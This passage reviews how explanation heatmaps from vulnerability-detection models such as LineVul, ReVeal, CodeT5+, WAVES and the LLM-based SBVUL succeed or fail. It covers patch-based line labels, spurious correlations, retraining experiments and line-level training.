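Big-Vul's line labels come from patches, which often don't change the dangerous statement. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) identified the exploitable statements, those that perform the unsafe operation, in 200 real vulnerable functions. The patches changed only 37% of these statements. In 113 functions, the patch changed none of them, and 58 patches only inserted new code.

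The libxml2 patch is one example, since it only adds a check before the memcpy. If a test accepted only changed lines, a heatmap that marked every exploitable statement and nothing else would score zero on more than half of these functions. Cheng et al. and Hu et al. reduce this problem by also including lines connected to the change through data or control flow.

### Spurious correlations

LineVul's alarm about the PHP function with a type confusion is the clearest case of a heatmap that misses the flaw because of the detector. The heatmap marks tokens in the harmless matrix. These tokens occur together in 198 vulnerable and 67 clean training functions, so about 75% of the functions that contain them are vulnerable, compared with 7% of the whole dataset. A detector therefore lowers its training error by reacting to them.

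A correlation like this can arise when one project supplies many of the vulnerable examples. The project's formatting, naming habits and preferred program structure then become signs of a vulnerability. Imgrund and colleagues call such features confounders, and estimate what a detector would achieve without them:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_a P(Y | C, A = a) · P(a)

Y is the label, C stands for the features that cause the flaw, and A stands for features such as style. The formula averages over all styles a, so no single style can reveal the label. In practice, the method rewrites the test functions by reformatting them, renaming variables or obfuscating the code. It then averages the results, giving more weight to versions that a language model scored as more natural.

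LineVul's accuracy, averaged over both classes, fell from 93.1% to 58.7%. ReVeal's barely changed, from 63.6% to 64.2%, so it depended little on style. But ReVeal wasn't very accurate to begin with, since guessing gives 50%.

Pintore and colleagues give a less conclusive example. In one function, the flaw is a strcpy, but a CodeBERT detector gives high relevance to a memcpy four lines below. Among 10,018 vulnerable training samples, memcpy occurs in 766 and strcpy in 36. These counts make a spurious correlation plausible, but unlike the counts in the PHP example, they don't cover clean functions. Memcpy may be just as common there, in which case it would carry no information about the label.

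A misleading heatmap can still help whoever built the detector. In *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022) use explanations systematically to find problems in a model's design and training, instead of inspecting examples one by one. They found that a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign's data consistently relied on spurious correlations.

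### A bad heatmap or a bad detector

When a heatmap misses the flaw, either the method or the detector may be at fault:

| | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reacts to the flaw | Marks the flaw | May mark anything |
| Detector reacts to something else | Marks something else | May mark the flaw by luck |

One way to separate them is to keep the explanation method and change the detector. Cheng and colleagues retrained ReVeal on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differ mainly in the fixing lines. The retrained detector was about as accurate as the old one on the flaw types they compared. Coverage of the fixing lines, with seven marked nodes, changed as follows:

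| Method | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 |

GradCAM's formula did not change when the detector was retrained, so its earlier misses probably came partly from the detector. The results of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did not reflect the retraining, which suggests a weakness in those methods. But both conclusions assume that retraining made ReVeal rely more on the fixing lines. Masking those lines lowered the old detector's score by 0.179 and the retrained detector's by 0.154, which suggests that ReVeal came to rely on them less. The experiment also used only artificial programs.

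An engineer can also test the detector without a heatmap, by repairing the flaw in an unfamiliar way. In the example with the 50-character buffer, the usual repair in the dataset makes the buffer bigger. Cheng and colleagues instead shortened the copy or shrank the destination, and made similar repairs to other flaws the detectors had found. The seven detectors classified only 10% to 32% of these repaired samples as clean, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the usual repairs. They had mostly learned what typical repairs look like. The test needs only queries, so a customer of a hosted detector can run it too.

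In another test, Cheng and colleagues masked one to three random nodes or tokens at a time. Among the masks that flipped the verdict, 43% to 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither triggering nor fixing lines. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the code lies outside those lines. If 90% of all random masks fall outside them, a detector equally sensitive to every part of the code would also reach 90%.

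The opposite error, crediting a detector for a heatmap that would have marked the flaw anyway, is easier to overlook. Imgrund and colleagues trained the transformer CodeT5+ on original, reformatted and pre-tokenised code:

| Training code | Function-level accuracy | Top line is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 38.7% |
| Reformatted | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Pre-tokenised | 59.5% | 38.7% |
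| Random ranking | – | 26.9% |

All three versions located the flaw equally often, although at the function level one of them was barely better than guessing. Their line scores come from attention in the first layer, which training on vulnerabilities may hardly have changed. This attention may be higher on long or complicated lines, which are also more likely to contain a flaw. Ranking lines by length would be a useful control alongside the random control.

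The type of flaw matters as well. *SySeVR*, an extension of VulDeePecker, claims to cover many vulnerability types, but *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) found consistent accuracy above 90% for only 20% of them. A strange heatmap for one of the other types is more likely to be caused by the detector.

Wrong labels are a third possible source of error. *VulValidate* (2026) checks function-level labels by running code, then scores the original Devign, ReVeal and LineVul detectors against the corrected labels before retraining them. This separates the effect of wrong test labels from that of wrong training labels.

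Cao and colleagues first train the detector to withstand random perturbations of the code, then apply their explanation method. They report fewer spurious explanations.

### Training detectors to find the line

A detector that has learned only to classify functions has no direct reason to react to the flawed line. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning*, make the line part of the training without needing line labels. Their detector, WAVES, uses the fact that a vulnerable function must contain at least one vulnerable statement, while a clean function contains none. Training repeats these steps:

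1. A transformer reads the function and produces a vector for every token.
2. WAVES combines the token vectors of each statement in two ways. The maximum picks up a single suspicious detail, such as a variable type, and the average describes the whole statement.
3. Two classifiers score the statements.
4. The k statements with the highest scores receive the function's label, and the classifiers learn from these provisional labels.

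The model then classifies the function as flawed or not based on the scores of its statements. Gu and colleagues report that it localises flaws better than earlier models on three datasets and detects them about as well.

The provisional labels can also strengthen a spurious correlation. If WAVES ranks the matrix highest in the vulnerable PHP function, the matrix is labeled as vulnerable during training. Only clean functions with a similar matrix would lower its score again, and there are few of them.

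SBVUL, a system by Pinzger and colleagues, uses language models that can search the whole code repository. One agent proposes suspicious statements, and a second traces each one through the program and confirms it, rules it out or leaves it uncertain. SBVUL flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement, so the confirmed statements determine the verdict. The model's reasons for confirming a statement are still as hard to verify as any of its other output.

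The agents can also look at callers and callees, so in the libxml2 case they could follow the negative length in xmlStrncat back to the counter in xmlStrlen.

Pinzger and colleagues tested four language models on the 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Depending on the model, SBVUL confirmed a correct statement with an acceptable explanation in 26% to 73% of the vulnerable functions, but it also confirmed statements in 23% to 61% of the patched ones. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, classifying both versions correctly in 42% of pairs, against 33.8% for the best earlier system. At its highest precision, it found 60.5% of the exploitable statements, but fewer than a third of the statements it confirmed were correct.

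Opus 5.5 also drafted the list of exploitable statements, with access to each vulnerability's patch and description. Two of the researchers checked every function and revised only six. Their check makes gross errors unlikely, but where more than one statement could count as exploitable, the list may be biased towards the one Opus 5.5 would pick again.
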